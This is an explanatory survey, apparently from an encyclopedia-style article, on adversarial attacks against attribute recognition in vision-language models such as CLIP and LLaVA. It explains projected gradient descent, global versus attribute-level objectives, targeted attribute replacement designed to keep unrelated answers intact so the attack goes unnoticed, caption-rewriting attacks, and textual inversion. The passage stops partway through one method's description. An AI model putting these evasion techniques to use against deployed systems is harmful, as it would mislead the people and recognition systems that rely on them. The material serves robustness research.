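# Adversarial attacks on fine-grained attribute recognition in vision-language models

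## What does it mean to attack an attribute instead of a whole image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that relates images to text. Some VLMs score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others write answers to questions about one. An adversarial attack on a VLM changes a picture's pixels, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misinterprets the picture. Most published attacks target the picture's overall meaning. For example, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) made a VLM describe a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

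A smaller body of work attacks attributes, which are nameable properties of a thing or of one of its parts, such as a red coat, leather shoes or short hair. An attribute differs from the thing's class (a person) and from its identity (one particular person). *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a street scene in which the attack changes a model's answer about the colour of a pedestrian's coat, while its answers about the road stay correct.

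### How the models turn a picture into a score or an answer

The best-known scoring model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It combines two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. You can think of each list, called an embedding, as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. To compare a picture with a sentence, the model computes the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

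The encoders learn this from 400 million image-caption pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from the internet. In each step of contrastive training, the model computes the similarity of every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings alongside the 32,768 right ones. Training raises the similarity of the right pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. An earlier version that had to predict the exact words of each caption learned far more slowly. The contrastive task only requires matching each image with its caption as a whole, so the model is not trained separately to identify attributes such as the colour of a coat. The embedding captures colour to the extent that colour helps distinguish captions.

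A trained CLIP-type model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes one sentence per candidate, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the best match. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, write the score of candidate $i$ for an image $x$ as

$$\frac{\exp(\cos(f(x),t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f(x),t_j)/T)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the image embedding, $t_i$ the embedding of sentence $i$, and $T$ a constant, typically 0.01. The small constant matters to an attacker. If one sentence leads another by only 0.05 in cosine similarity, its score is already $e^5$, or about 148, times as high. A slight turn of the image's arrow can therefore reverse a confident answer.

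Generative VLMs, which write answers, have more parts. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), joins them in about the simplest way possible. CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of feature vectors $Z_v$, one for each patch of the picture. A single matrix $W$ (the projector) converts them into $H_v = W Z_v$, vectors of the same size as those that represent words in the language model. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence. Other VLMs use a more elaborate projector, such as the Q-Former, which condenses the picture into 32 vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) still describes the same three parts: a vision encoder, a small two-layer network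 as the projector, and a language model with up to 235 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained the projector first and then the projector and language model together, but they never changed the CLIP encoder. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that many generative VLMs contain CLIP or a variant of it as a frozen part. Anyone can download that encoder and study it, even if they know nothing about the rest of the system.

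### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images with a barely perceptible change that makes a network misclassify them. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to compute the change. This requires a limit on the size of the change and a procedure for finding the worst change within that limit.

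Attacks usually limit the perturbation δ with a budget ε under the maximum norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which lets every pixel value change by up to ε. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Budgets vary a good deal between papers, which makes success rates hard to compare. Cao and colleagues allow 8/255, while Zini and colleagues start at 0.05, about 13/255, and go up to 0.20, or 51/255, a change that is hard to call invisible.

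The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in one line, here with $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's error on the picture:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^t)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the error. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that increases the error, uses $\Pi_\varepsilon$ to return any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final errors were similar. That is a fair reason to treat PGD as a standard test, although their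 networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs.

Su and Balogh ran ten PGD steps with ε = 4/255 against a standard CLIP model on 13 classification datasets. The model's average accuracy fell from 62.57% to 0.11%.

The attack in that experiment was white-box, meaning that the attacker had the model's weights and could compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker can at most submit pictures and read the output, but can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker does have, and then show the result to the victim, the model the attack is meant to fool. If the victim is fooled too, the attack transfers. Szegedy and colleagues saw transfer in their first experiments: digits perturbed against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Frozen encoders make the distinction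 between white-box and black-box attacks less clear. Against open-source victims, Cao and colleagues built their surrogate around the same vision encoder that the victim contains, so the attack counts as black-box although the attacker has an important part of the victim.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, add the attacker's goal to this list of conditions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, whereas a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder. Zini and colleagues attacked four small open VLMs through their vision encoders alone, which hold between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. They used a language model to judge the resulting one-sentence descriptions. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted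 attacks, which had to make the model describe one random photograph as if it were another, succeeded between 1.6% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and the budget. Phi-3.5-Vision almost never gave the chosen description, but it stopped giving the original one as readily as Qwen2.5-VL did.

### The two objectives side by side

Early attacks on classifiers pushed a picture away from its correct label. Many tasks for VLMs, such as finding the caption that goes with a photograph, have no fixed labels. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, therefore attacked the embedding directly. In its simplest untargeted form, such a global attack solves

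$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for the whole image and $D$ a measure of distance, for example squared distance. A targeted version pulls $f(x+\delta)$ towards the embedding of a chosen sentence or picture instead. This is quick and, on the surrogate itself, very effective. Zhao and colleagues took photographs that had nothing to do with a given sentence and raised their average similarity to it from 0.142 to 0.570 on one CLIP model, in about 0.6 seconds per picture. Pictures that an image generator had made from the sentence reached only 0.313.

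An attribute-level attack states its objective for one or more separate attributes. Let $a_i(x)$ be a vector that stands for attribute $i$ of the image, say the coat or the shoes. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(a_i(x+\delta),\,a_i(x)\big)$$

with $n = 1$ for a single attribute. The search procedure can stay the same. What changes is the quantity it increases.

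A toy example with three-number embeddings shows why that matters. The first number is positive for a person and negative for a dog, the second represents a red coat, and the third represents a blue coat. A photograph of a person in a red coat has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The text embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for "a person", (−1, 0, 0) for "a dog", (0, 1, 0) for "red coat" and (0, 0, 1) for "blue coat". In this example, the pixel budget is large enough to change one of these features but not all of them.

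| Image | Embedding | Similarity to clean image | "a person" | "a dog" | "red coat" | "blue coat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After a global attack | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.28 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After an attack on the coat | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The global attack looks like a complete success. The picture now matches "a dog", and its similarity to the original has dropped below zero. Yet "red coat" still beats "blue coat" by as much as before, so the model has a dog in a red coat. The attack on the coat does the reverse: person stays person, and the colour changes. Measured by the global objective it would be a poor attack, since it moves the embedding by a squared distance of 0.72, against 2.56 for the other. An attacker who maximises overall distance has every reason to flip the largest component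 and none to bother with the coat. (Without a budget the attacker would send the embedding to its exact opposite, and red would lose its lead too.)

In *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks using CLIP concentrate on an image's most distinctive features and leave others intact, because they use a single objective for the whole image. Zhang and colleagues found a related result for ALBEF, a model that adds a third encoder to combine image and text. With ε = 2/255, attacking the one vector that summarises the image spoiled the top-ranked caption in 48.7% of cases, while attacking all the vectors from the image encoder spoiled it in 59.2%. Those vectors represent patches of the image, not attributes, so the result supports only the idea that the summary vector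 is not always the best target.

The toy example drastically simplifies real embeddings by giving each attribute its own number. Szegedy and colleagues found that single units in a network's upper layers were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. A real embedding has no separate entry for coat colour, and a change that affects the coat may well affect the shoes too. To use the formula above, an attacker must first get the vectors $a_i(x)$. Bian and colleagues obtain them as pseudo-tokens, which are learned vectors that replace words in a sentence about the person.

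### Destroying every attribute, or replacing one

Attackers use attribute-level objectives for two different ends. One is to destroy as many attributes as possible, so that recognition fails altogether. Bian and colleagues attack five at once: upper clothing, lower clothing, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. This kind of attacker doesn't care what the model mistakes a coat for, or whether a person inspecting the output would find it odd.

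The other end is to replace a single attribute and leave the rest alone. That calls for a second term in the objective:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(a_k(x+\delta),\,a^{*}\big) + \lambda \sum_{i\neq k} D\big(a_i(x+\delta),\,a_i(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls attribute $k$ towards the chosen value $a^{*}$, and the second penalises any change in the other attributes, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. Cao and colleagues use an objective of this general form. They argue that damage to unrelated content would reveal the attack, so avoiding that damage is part of the goal.

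Some attacks involve both attributes and classes. In an early example, *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, Shafiee and Elhamifar (2022) learned one reusable perturbation per attribute and combined them to make a model name the wrong class, so the attributes were only a means. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) explicitly separates the cases for models that recognise unfamiliar classes from described concepts. One of its attacks alters the concepts but keeps the predicted class the same, so checking only the class label would miss it. Another lets the class change too.

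The VLM's role also varies between studies, which affects what a successful attack demonstrates. Bian and colleagues use CLIP to supply a space in which "shoes" and "hairstyle" have usable vectors, but the victim is a separate recognition network that need not process any text. If the attack succeeds, the features CLIP associates with those words overlap with features the victim depends on. CLIP, or a chatbot built on it, would not necessarily misreport the shoes. Cao and colleagues instead attack a generative VLM, and the result is its wrong answer. They also use parts of a VLM as the surrogate, but the two studies differ in which system makes the error.

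### Three tasks that recur

Person re-identification (re-id) means finding pictures of the same person taken by different cameras. The system computes an embedding of a query picture and ranks a gallery of stored pictures by similarity. An attack succeeds when the right person drops down the ranking. The system has no list of names or descriptions to choose from, and its training labels are just index numbers. Attributes still matter a great deal because all the pictures show people, and small differences in clothing, shoes or hair do much to distinguish them. Because every picture shows a person, one sentence template can also serve for all of them, which would not work for a dataset that mixes cars with birds.

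A pedestrian attribute recognition system outputs a probability for each attribute on a fixed list, such as gender, hairstyle, shoes and carried items. *Adversarial Semantic and Label Perturbation Attack for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks PromptPAR, a recogniser that turns each attribute into a sentence and encodes it with CLIP's text encoder, so the VLM is part of the system under attack. The attack, with a perturbation budget of 10/255, swaps labels within a body part, so that one kind of upper-body clothing becomes another. Each swap is a targeted replacement, but Kong and colleagues judge the attack by how far it lowers the recogniser's overall performance, which is closer to destruction.

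Visual question answering is the natural test for generative VLMs. The model receives a picture and a question, such as what colour the coat is, and writes an answer. Because one can ask several questions about the same picture, the task can show both whether a replacement attack changes the targeted answer and whether it leaves other answers intact. Cao and colleagues pair each question they attack with another about a different region of the image. They report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions that get the attacker's chosen answer, and CleanACC, the share of unrelated questions that the model still answers correctly. An attack that made the model see the whole street as a beach might have a high ASR, but its CleanACC would be low.

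## How well do these models recognise attributes before anyone attacks them?

Evaluations need to leave out questions that a model already gets wrong without an attack, such as the colour of a coat in an unaltered photograph, because changing a wrong answer doesn't show that the attack works. How many questions this excludes depends on what counts as recognising an attribute. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, distinguish two abilities. Concept recognition means that a model scores every colour or shape in the picture above every absent one. For a picture of a red cube and a blue ball, "red" and "blue" both score above "green". Object recognition means that the model also scores the combinations in the picture above all others, so "red cube" scores above "blue cube". A model that does both can bind attributes to objects, whereas a model with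 only concept recognition treats the picture as an unordered bag of words and cannot tell "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball".

CLIP-type models are good at recognising which attributes appear in an image but poor at matching each attribute to the right object. This weakness may not matter much for a photograph of one person in one coat, but it does matter when the picture contains two coats, or a red coat above blue trousers.

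### Why contrastive training rarely rewards binding

In contrastive training, the wrong captions come from other, mostly unrelated pictures. If an image shows a red cube and a blue ball, a model can reject captions about kittens or kitchens from their words alone. Training would penalise a model for ignoring which colour goes with which object only if a wrong caption paired the same words differently, as in "a blue cube and a red ball", and such captions are rare.

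Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculates how rarely binding pays. Take any model that binds, and compare it with a version that gives all captions with the same words the same score. The difference in training loss is at most

$$p \log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

where $p$ is the share of wrong captions that contain the same words as the right one, Δ the margin by which the model rejects all other captions, and $R$ the spread of its scores among captions with the same words. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the second term is negligible, perfect binding lowers the loss by no more than 0.00007. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69. Lo also proves that a model with its bindings exactly reversed would pay hardly any penalty. The proof assumes one wrong caption per comparison, whereas CLIP's training uses thousands at once, so the exact figure does not carry over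 to CLIP.

Training captions make attribute recognition worse. According to *FineGen* (2026), standard captions describe the main objects and the scene but often omit colour, material, texture and state. *SuperCLIP* (2025) traces CLIP's trouble with fine attributes to short and ambiguous web captions. But entirely replacing the original captions with richer, rewritten ones made CLIP models worse.

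### Scores on clean pictures

The two best-known early tests, ARO and SugarCrepe, date from 2023. Each gives the model a photograph with a correct caption and an altered one. The caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph counts as the model's choice, so guessing scores 50%. SugarCrepe has 7,511 such trials of seven types, according to *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026). SugarCrepe's designers had ChatGPT write the altered captions and filtered out nonsensical ones, which a model could reject without using the photograph.

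Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on ARO and SugarCrepe. It scored 63% on ARO's attribute questions. On SugarCrepe, it scored 80% when the altered caption replaced a word and 62% when it swapped two. One would expect this gap from a bag-of-words model, because the replacement word matches nothing in the picture, while swapped words all still do. On computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP's accuracy was 50% to 56%.

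Newer tests require more than one correct comparison. SugarCrepe++ provides two correct captions in different words, and the model must score both higher than the wrong one. BiVLC adds a picture that fits the wrong caption, and the model must match each picture with its own caption. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) reports CLIP's scores on SugarCrepe++, and *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports them on BiVLC.

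| Test | Kind of change | Guessing | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO | attributes swapped | 50% | 63% |
| SugarCrepe | objects or attributes swapped | 50% | 62% |
| SugarCrepe++ | attributes swapped | 33% | 45% |
| BiVLC | objects or attributes swapped | 17% | 14% |

Greater size did not help CLIP on the attribute swaps in SugarCrepe++, where a model with nearly three times as many parameters scored 44.5% and the smaller one 45.2%. Training on swapped captions does help. In the comparison by Koishigarina and colleagues, NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained that way, scored 71% on ARO's attributes and 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps. Some of the gains from this kind of training may be specific to the test. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) finds that methods trained on altered captions often score considerably lower on SugarCrepe++.

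Generative VLMs do much better, but how much better depends heavily on the questions. *CDH-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary pictures with pictures that contradict common sense. On multiple-choice questions about attributes, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 93% correctly for the ordinary pictures and 84% for the others. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 93% to 69%. Part of the accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore probably comes from knowing what objects usually look like. A model may barely use the pixels when it answers that a tyre is black, so an attack's failure to change that answer doesn't necessarily mean the visual encoder is robust.

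Questions that span several images are harder still. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 58% on the attribute questions of the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), compared with 75% or more on questions about whether an object was present. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40% on the attribute questions. *FINER* (2026) finds that frontier models also make mistakes when a question contains one false detail.

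Models that can answer an easy question correctly do not always do so. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, not all of them about pictures. Given several tries, the 18 models tested could solve nearly all of them, but their answers often varied between tries and between slightly different versions of a prompt. This inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. A single changed answer in a test of an attack could therefore be ordinary inconsistency, so it is worth asking about the clean picture several times too.

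### Is the information missing, or does cosine similarity fail to use it?

A low score on swapped captions could mean that CLIP's image vector does not record which colour belongs to which object, or that it records this in a form that cosine similarity with the text vector misses. The difference matters to an attacker because many target models do not compare images with captions this way. A generative VLM passes CLIP's features through trained layers, which might extract the colour-object pairings that cosine similarity misses.

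*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) argues that the representations themselves do not bind attributes to objects. When CLIP is given an image of a red square and a green circle with the prompt "a green square", it splits its attention between the two shapes, though neither is a green square. But the test includes the prompt, so it cannot show whether the problem is a poor image vector or a poor match with the text.

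Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's image and text vectors separately. They froze the model and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one fact from a vector, here the colour of a given object. No combination of object and colour in the test set had appeared in training. On two-object scenes from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors. A probe that could detect which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would be right half the time by picking one of them, so 50% is a better baseline than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing among eight colours. A more informative control is a pair of encoders that the researchers trained to recognise attributes without binding them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text, and CLIP's image vectors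 clearly did better. This advantage shrinks in crowded scenes, where accuracy from CLIP's image vectors falls to around 60%.

They then tried to repair the match by replacing the inner product of the image and text vectors, $\langle f(x), t\rangle$, with $\langle f(x), At\rangle$, where $A$ is a single matrix trained on correct and swapped captions. They kept CLIP frozen. Accuracy on CLEVR's swapped captions rose from 58% to 95%, which a matrix could hardly achieve if the vectors lacked the information. On photographs, accuracy rose much less, from 63% to 69% on ARO's attributes and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The evidence that the information is present but misaligned is therefore strong for coloured shapes but only suggestive for photographs.

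The follow-up by Uselis and colleagues helps explain the misalignment. They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives a vector that behaves almost exactly like that of the edited scene. But the vector for "red cube" does not follow from those for "red" and "cube" by any simple rule. When the researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from lists of colours and shapes, accuracy on objects with unseen combinations never exceeded 20%. The text encoder has to do something like this prediction, which is much harder than reading a colour out of an image vector.

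CLIP's failure to match attributes to the right objects looks like a product of its training more than of cosine similarity itself. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out conditions for an ideal embedding space, including that images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings must not point the same way, and argues that no space can meet them all. But Lo restates the conditions for binding and proves that this version can be met, with as few as four dimensions for a two-object scene. Uselis and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models from scratch on synthetic scenes with 125,000 possible objects. Recognition of unseen objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

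Lo's measurements put a good part of the trouble on the text side. If $t$ and $t'$ are the vectors for a caption and its swapped version, the image can prefer one to the other by at most

$$|\langle f(x),\, t - t'\rangle| \le \|t - t'\|$$

because $f(x)$ has length 1. When the two captions get nearly the same vector, no image encoder can tell them apart by much. Across 14 models, the average distance between the paired captions in each part of SugarCrepe correlated with accuracy at 0.99, although that is a correlation over a handful of parts.

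### Writing the image vector in words

An attribute-level attack needs more than the presence of the information. It needs a direction in the vector that corresponds to the attribute. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for such directions in CLIP's attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that collect information from the patches of the picture. CLIP's image vector is approximately a sum of what each head contributes from each patch:

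$$f(x) \approx \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}}\ \sum_{\text{patches}} c_{i,l,h}$$

Each term lies in the same space as the text vectors, so one can compare it with sentences. The last four layers have nearly all the direct effect on the result. For each head in those layers, the algorithm searches 3,498 descriptions for the one whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across pictures. It then removes that direction and repeats the search.

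For one head, the leading descriptions included "a charcoal gray color" and "Image with a red color". Others specialised in textures, shapes or the number of objects. With 60 descriptions per head and everything else replaced by averages, CLIP still classified 72.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 75.3% before. On a dataset that puts water birds on land backgrounds and land birds on water, removing the heads labelled as responding to location raised accuracy on the worst group from 48% to 73%. This is close to an attribute-level edit, because it reduces the influence of the background while preserving that of the bird. However, many heads have no such clear role, and Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct effects, not what earlier layers pass on to later ones. The newer method in *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels heads using only the model's weights, not pictures.

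*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) works on the finished vector instead. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) explains, SpLiCE solves

$$\min_{c}\ \|f(x) - Dc\|_2^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1$$

where the columns of $D$ are text vectors for a fixed vocabulary and the second term keeps the list of words short. The result might be "coat, red, street", with a weight for each. With a vocabulary of single words, such a list is a bag of words by construction. It can reveal that an attack has removed "red", but not whose coat was red.

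### Attacks that change only the caption

If CLIP prefers some false captions to true ones on clean pictures, an attacker can go looking for them. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?*, had the language model Llama-3.1-8B rewrite captions of photographs from the COCO dataset. One of their prompts for attributes gives the example of turning "a red apple and a purple grape" into a purple apple and a red grape. A rewritten caption $\tilde t$ succeeds if it meets four conditions:

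1. CLIP gives it a higher cosine similarity with the picture than the original caption $t$.
2. Three language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another all find that $\tilde t$ does not follow from $t$.
3. The number of word edits is less than half the average caption length.
4. It obeys the instructions, which rule out simple negations such as adding "not".

The language model succeeded on 6.9% of captions with one attempt each and on 19.2% with the best of four attempts. Ahn and colleagues then fine-tuned it on its own successful captions, chosen for variety from 64 attempts per caption, and the rate with four attempts rose to 42.1%. When they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether the caption matched the picture, it preferred the false caption in 36.4% of cases. These rates cover all kinds of edits, including changed objects and actions, so they are not rates for attributes alone.

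The second condition is also weaker than it looks, because a caption that does not follow from another may still be true of the picture. For example, "a man in a red coat and leather shoes" does not follow from "a man in a red coat", but the man may be wearing leather shoes. Human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic judgement, but they checked only 50 samples, all from videos.

A pixel attack moves the image vector while the sentence stays fixed, and a caption attack does the reverse. The caption attacker needs only the model's output vectors, not its gradients, and anyone who compares the new caption with the picture can usually see the mistake. More importantly, a pixel attack can create an error where the model was right about the clean image, while a caption attack finds an error that was already there, which makes it closer to a harder version of SugarCrepe. Caption attacks also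 don't work against a person re-identification system that compares pictures only with other pictures.

The models share some of their errors. Of the captions selected to fool CLIP, 29.4% also fooled SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss, and 25.4% fooled NegCLIP. When Ahn and colleagues selected captions against NegCLIP directly, they succeeded 40.8% of the time, almost as often as against CLIP, even though NegCLIP was trained on swapped captions.

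## How is an image turned into words that a text encoder can read?

SpLiCE describes an image vector with words from a fixed vocabulary, so it misses anything the vocabulary has no word for. Textual inversion avoids this limit by inventing a word. A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a learned vector for each token in a table, and computes its output from those vectors. A researcher can therefore insert a vector that is not in the table. The encoder processes this new vector, called a pseudo-token, as it would any other word, so the pseudo-token can appear within an ordinary sentence.

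### From two hours per word to a single pass

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, devised textual inversion for image generation. Suppose a user has three to five photographs of a particular teapot and wants a picture of that teapot on a beach. No existing word picks it out. Gal and colleagues froze the whole image generator and searched for one new word vector $v$:

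$$v_* = \arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y_v))\|_2^2\big]$$

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, guided by a sentence. Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of one of the photographs with noise ε added at strength $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. The sentence $y_v$ is something like "A photo of" followed by the new word, and $c$ is the text encoder. The search keeps whichever $v$ best helps the model restore the photographs. The search took 5,000 steps, or about two hours per object.

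Gal and colleagues also tried two or three pseudo-tokens per object. These reproduced the object about as well as a single one did, but made the object considerably harder to put in new scenes. In general, the further a vector was from those of real words, the better it captured the object's details and the worse it combined with other text.

One of their variants was an early attempt to separate content by sentence structure. It used sentences of the form "A photo of $S_*$ with $S_i$", where all the photographs shared $S_*$ and each had its own $S_i$. $S_*$ was meant to represent the object and $S_i$ the background, but the variant did not improve on a single pseudo-token.

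Two hours per word is too slow for a search engine, so researchers trained networks to predict the vector. *Pic2Word* (Saito, Sohn and colleagues, 2023) does this for composed image retrieval, in which the user searches with a picture and a text that modifies it, such as a photograph of a dress and the words "with blue floral print". A three-layer network with about 0.8 million parameters turns CLIP's image vector into one pseudo-token, which completes the sentence "a photo of". Contrastive training on three million images adjusts only this network, leaving both CLIP encoders frozen, until each sentence vector matches its own image better than the others in the batch. On 13,164 other photographs, the sentence vector matched its own photograph best 99.8% of the time, so a single pseudo-token can hold enough information to distinguish one picture from thousands of others.

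A pseudo-token that matches the picture may still not work as a word. Baldrati, Agnolucci and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Composed Image Retrieval with Textual Inversion*, found that if training rewards only similarity to the image, the pseudo-token moves into sparse regions of the word space and combines poorly with real words. They therefore had a small GPT model continue a phrase such as "a photo of dog", replaced "dog" with the pseudo-token, and also trained the pseudo-token to give the two sentences similar vectors. On a fashion dataset, this raised the share of searches with the target among the top ten results from 17.9% to 22.4%. They then trained a network to approximate the optimised pseudo-tokens in one pass, with almost no loss of accuracy on that dataset when they used the smaller CLIP model.

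Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Pedestrian is Worth One Prompt*, applied inversion to person re-identification using the sentence "A photo of a $S_*$ person". Their network also has three layers, but its training treats all pictures of the same person as correct matches for one another, because a person's clothes should get a similar description from every camera. The sentence then guides a module that picks out relevant patches of the image. After training, they found that "A photo of a person", without the pseudo-token $S_*$, gave comparable results, so the pseudo-token may have helped mainly during training.

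### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

Inversion has to deal with an oddity of CLIP-type models. Although training pulls matching images and captions together, image vectors and text vectors end up in separate regions of the shared space. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures this modality gap as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

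$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} f(x_n) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} t_n$$

There is still no mechanistic account of how the modality gap arises, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). A common explanation is that the two untrained encoders each map their inputs into a narrow cone, the cones point in different directions, and contrastive training fails to bring them together. But *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) shows that a related condition, in which the initial vectors occupy only a few dimensions, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap.

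An apparently simpler way to turn an image vector into a text vector is to subtract Δ. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the separation between the averages, measured by squared length. They also showed that in classification, subtracting a fixed Δ amounts to giving each class a constant bonus or penalty. The score for a sentence $t$ becomes

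$$\langle f(x)-\Delta,\ t\rangle = \langle f(x),t\rangle - \langle \Delta,t\rangle$$

and the last term is the same for every picture. Subtracting Δ can therefore change which sentence wins, and accuracy with it, but the score of "red coat" shifts by the same amount whether or not the coat is red. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) adds that shifting the averages does not make the two sets of vectors match, because some of the information in them is specific to images or to text. Subtraction also yields a vector for a whole sentence, with no separate places for a coat and shoes.

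In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) tested inversion on image search. They optimised a pseudo-token for each picture separately and searched for similar pictures with the resulting sentence vector instead of the image vector. With a large CLIP model, mean average precision, which measures how high the right pictures rank, rose from 52.0% to 55.3% on average across 15 datasets. The sentence vector cannot contain more information about the picture than the image vector it came from. Mistretta and colleagues attribute the gain to CLIP's training, which compares images only with text and leaves the distances between images poorly calibrated. The same substitution lowered accuracy at matching pictures with class names from 72.2% to 68.4%, because it replaced an image-text comparison with a text-text one.

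The number of pseudo-tokens matters too. With one, the sentence vector stayed in the text region and never fully matched the image vector, while with four it came close to a perfect match by drifting into the image region. Retrieval was best at step 17, when the sentence vector was still about as similar to images as ordinary text is. By step 1,000, the advantage over the image vector had almost disappeared. Mistretta and colleagues also removed the advantage by retraining CLIP to close the gap between the text and image regions, but this made retrieval considerably worse overall.

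### Five blanks in one sentence

Bian and colleagues needed separate vectors for separate attributes, and a single pseudo-token does not provide them. They therefore wrote a sentence with five blanks and trained a network for each. The procedure has five steps:

1. A frozen image encoder $\mathcal V$ turns a picture $x$ of a person into a single vector, $v = \mathcal V(x)$.
2. Five networks, each with three fully connected layers, all receive this vector. Network $i$ outputs the pseudo-token for blank $i$: $S_i = f_i(v)$, for $i = 1,\dots,5$.
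3. The pseudo-tokens complete a sentence that opens with "A photo of a person wearing". The blanks for clothing are "$S_1$ on top" and "$S_2$ underneath", followed by "$S_3$ hairstyle", "$S_4$ shoes" and "carrying $S_5$".
4. A frozen text encoder $\mathcal T$ turns the completed sentence $\hat p$ into one vector, $\hat t = \mathcal T(\hat p)$.
5. A contrastive loss compares $\hat t$ with $v$, and training adjusts the five networks to reduce it.

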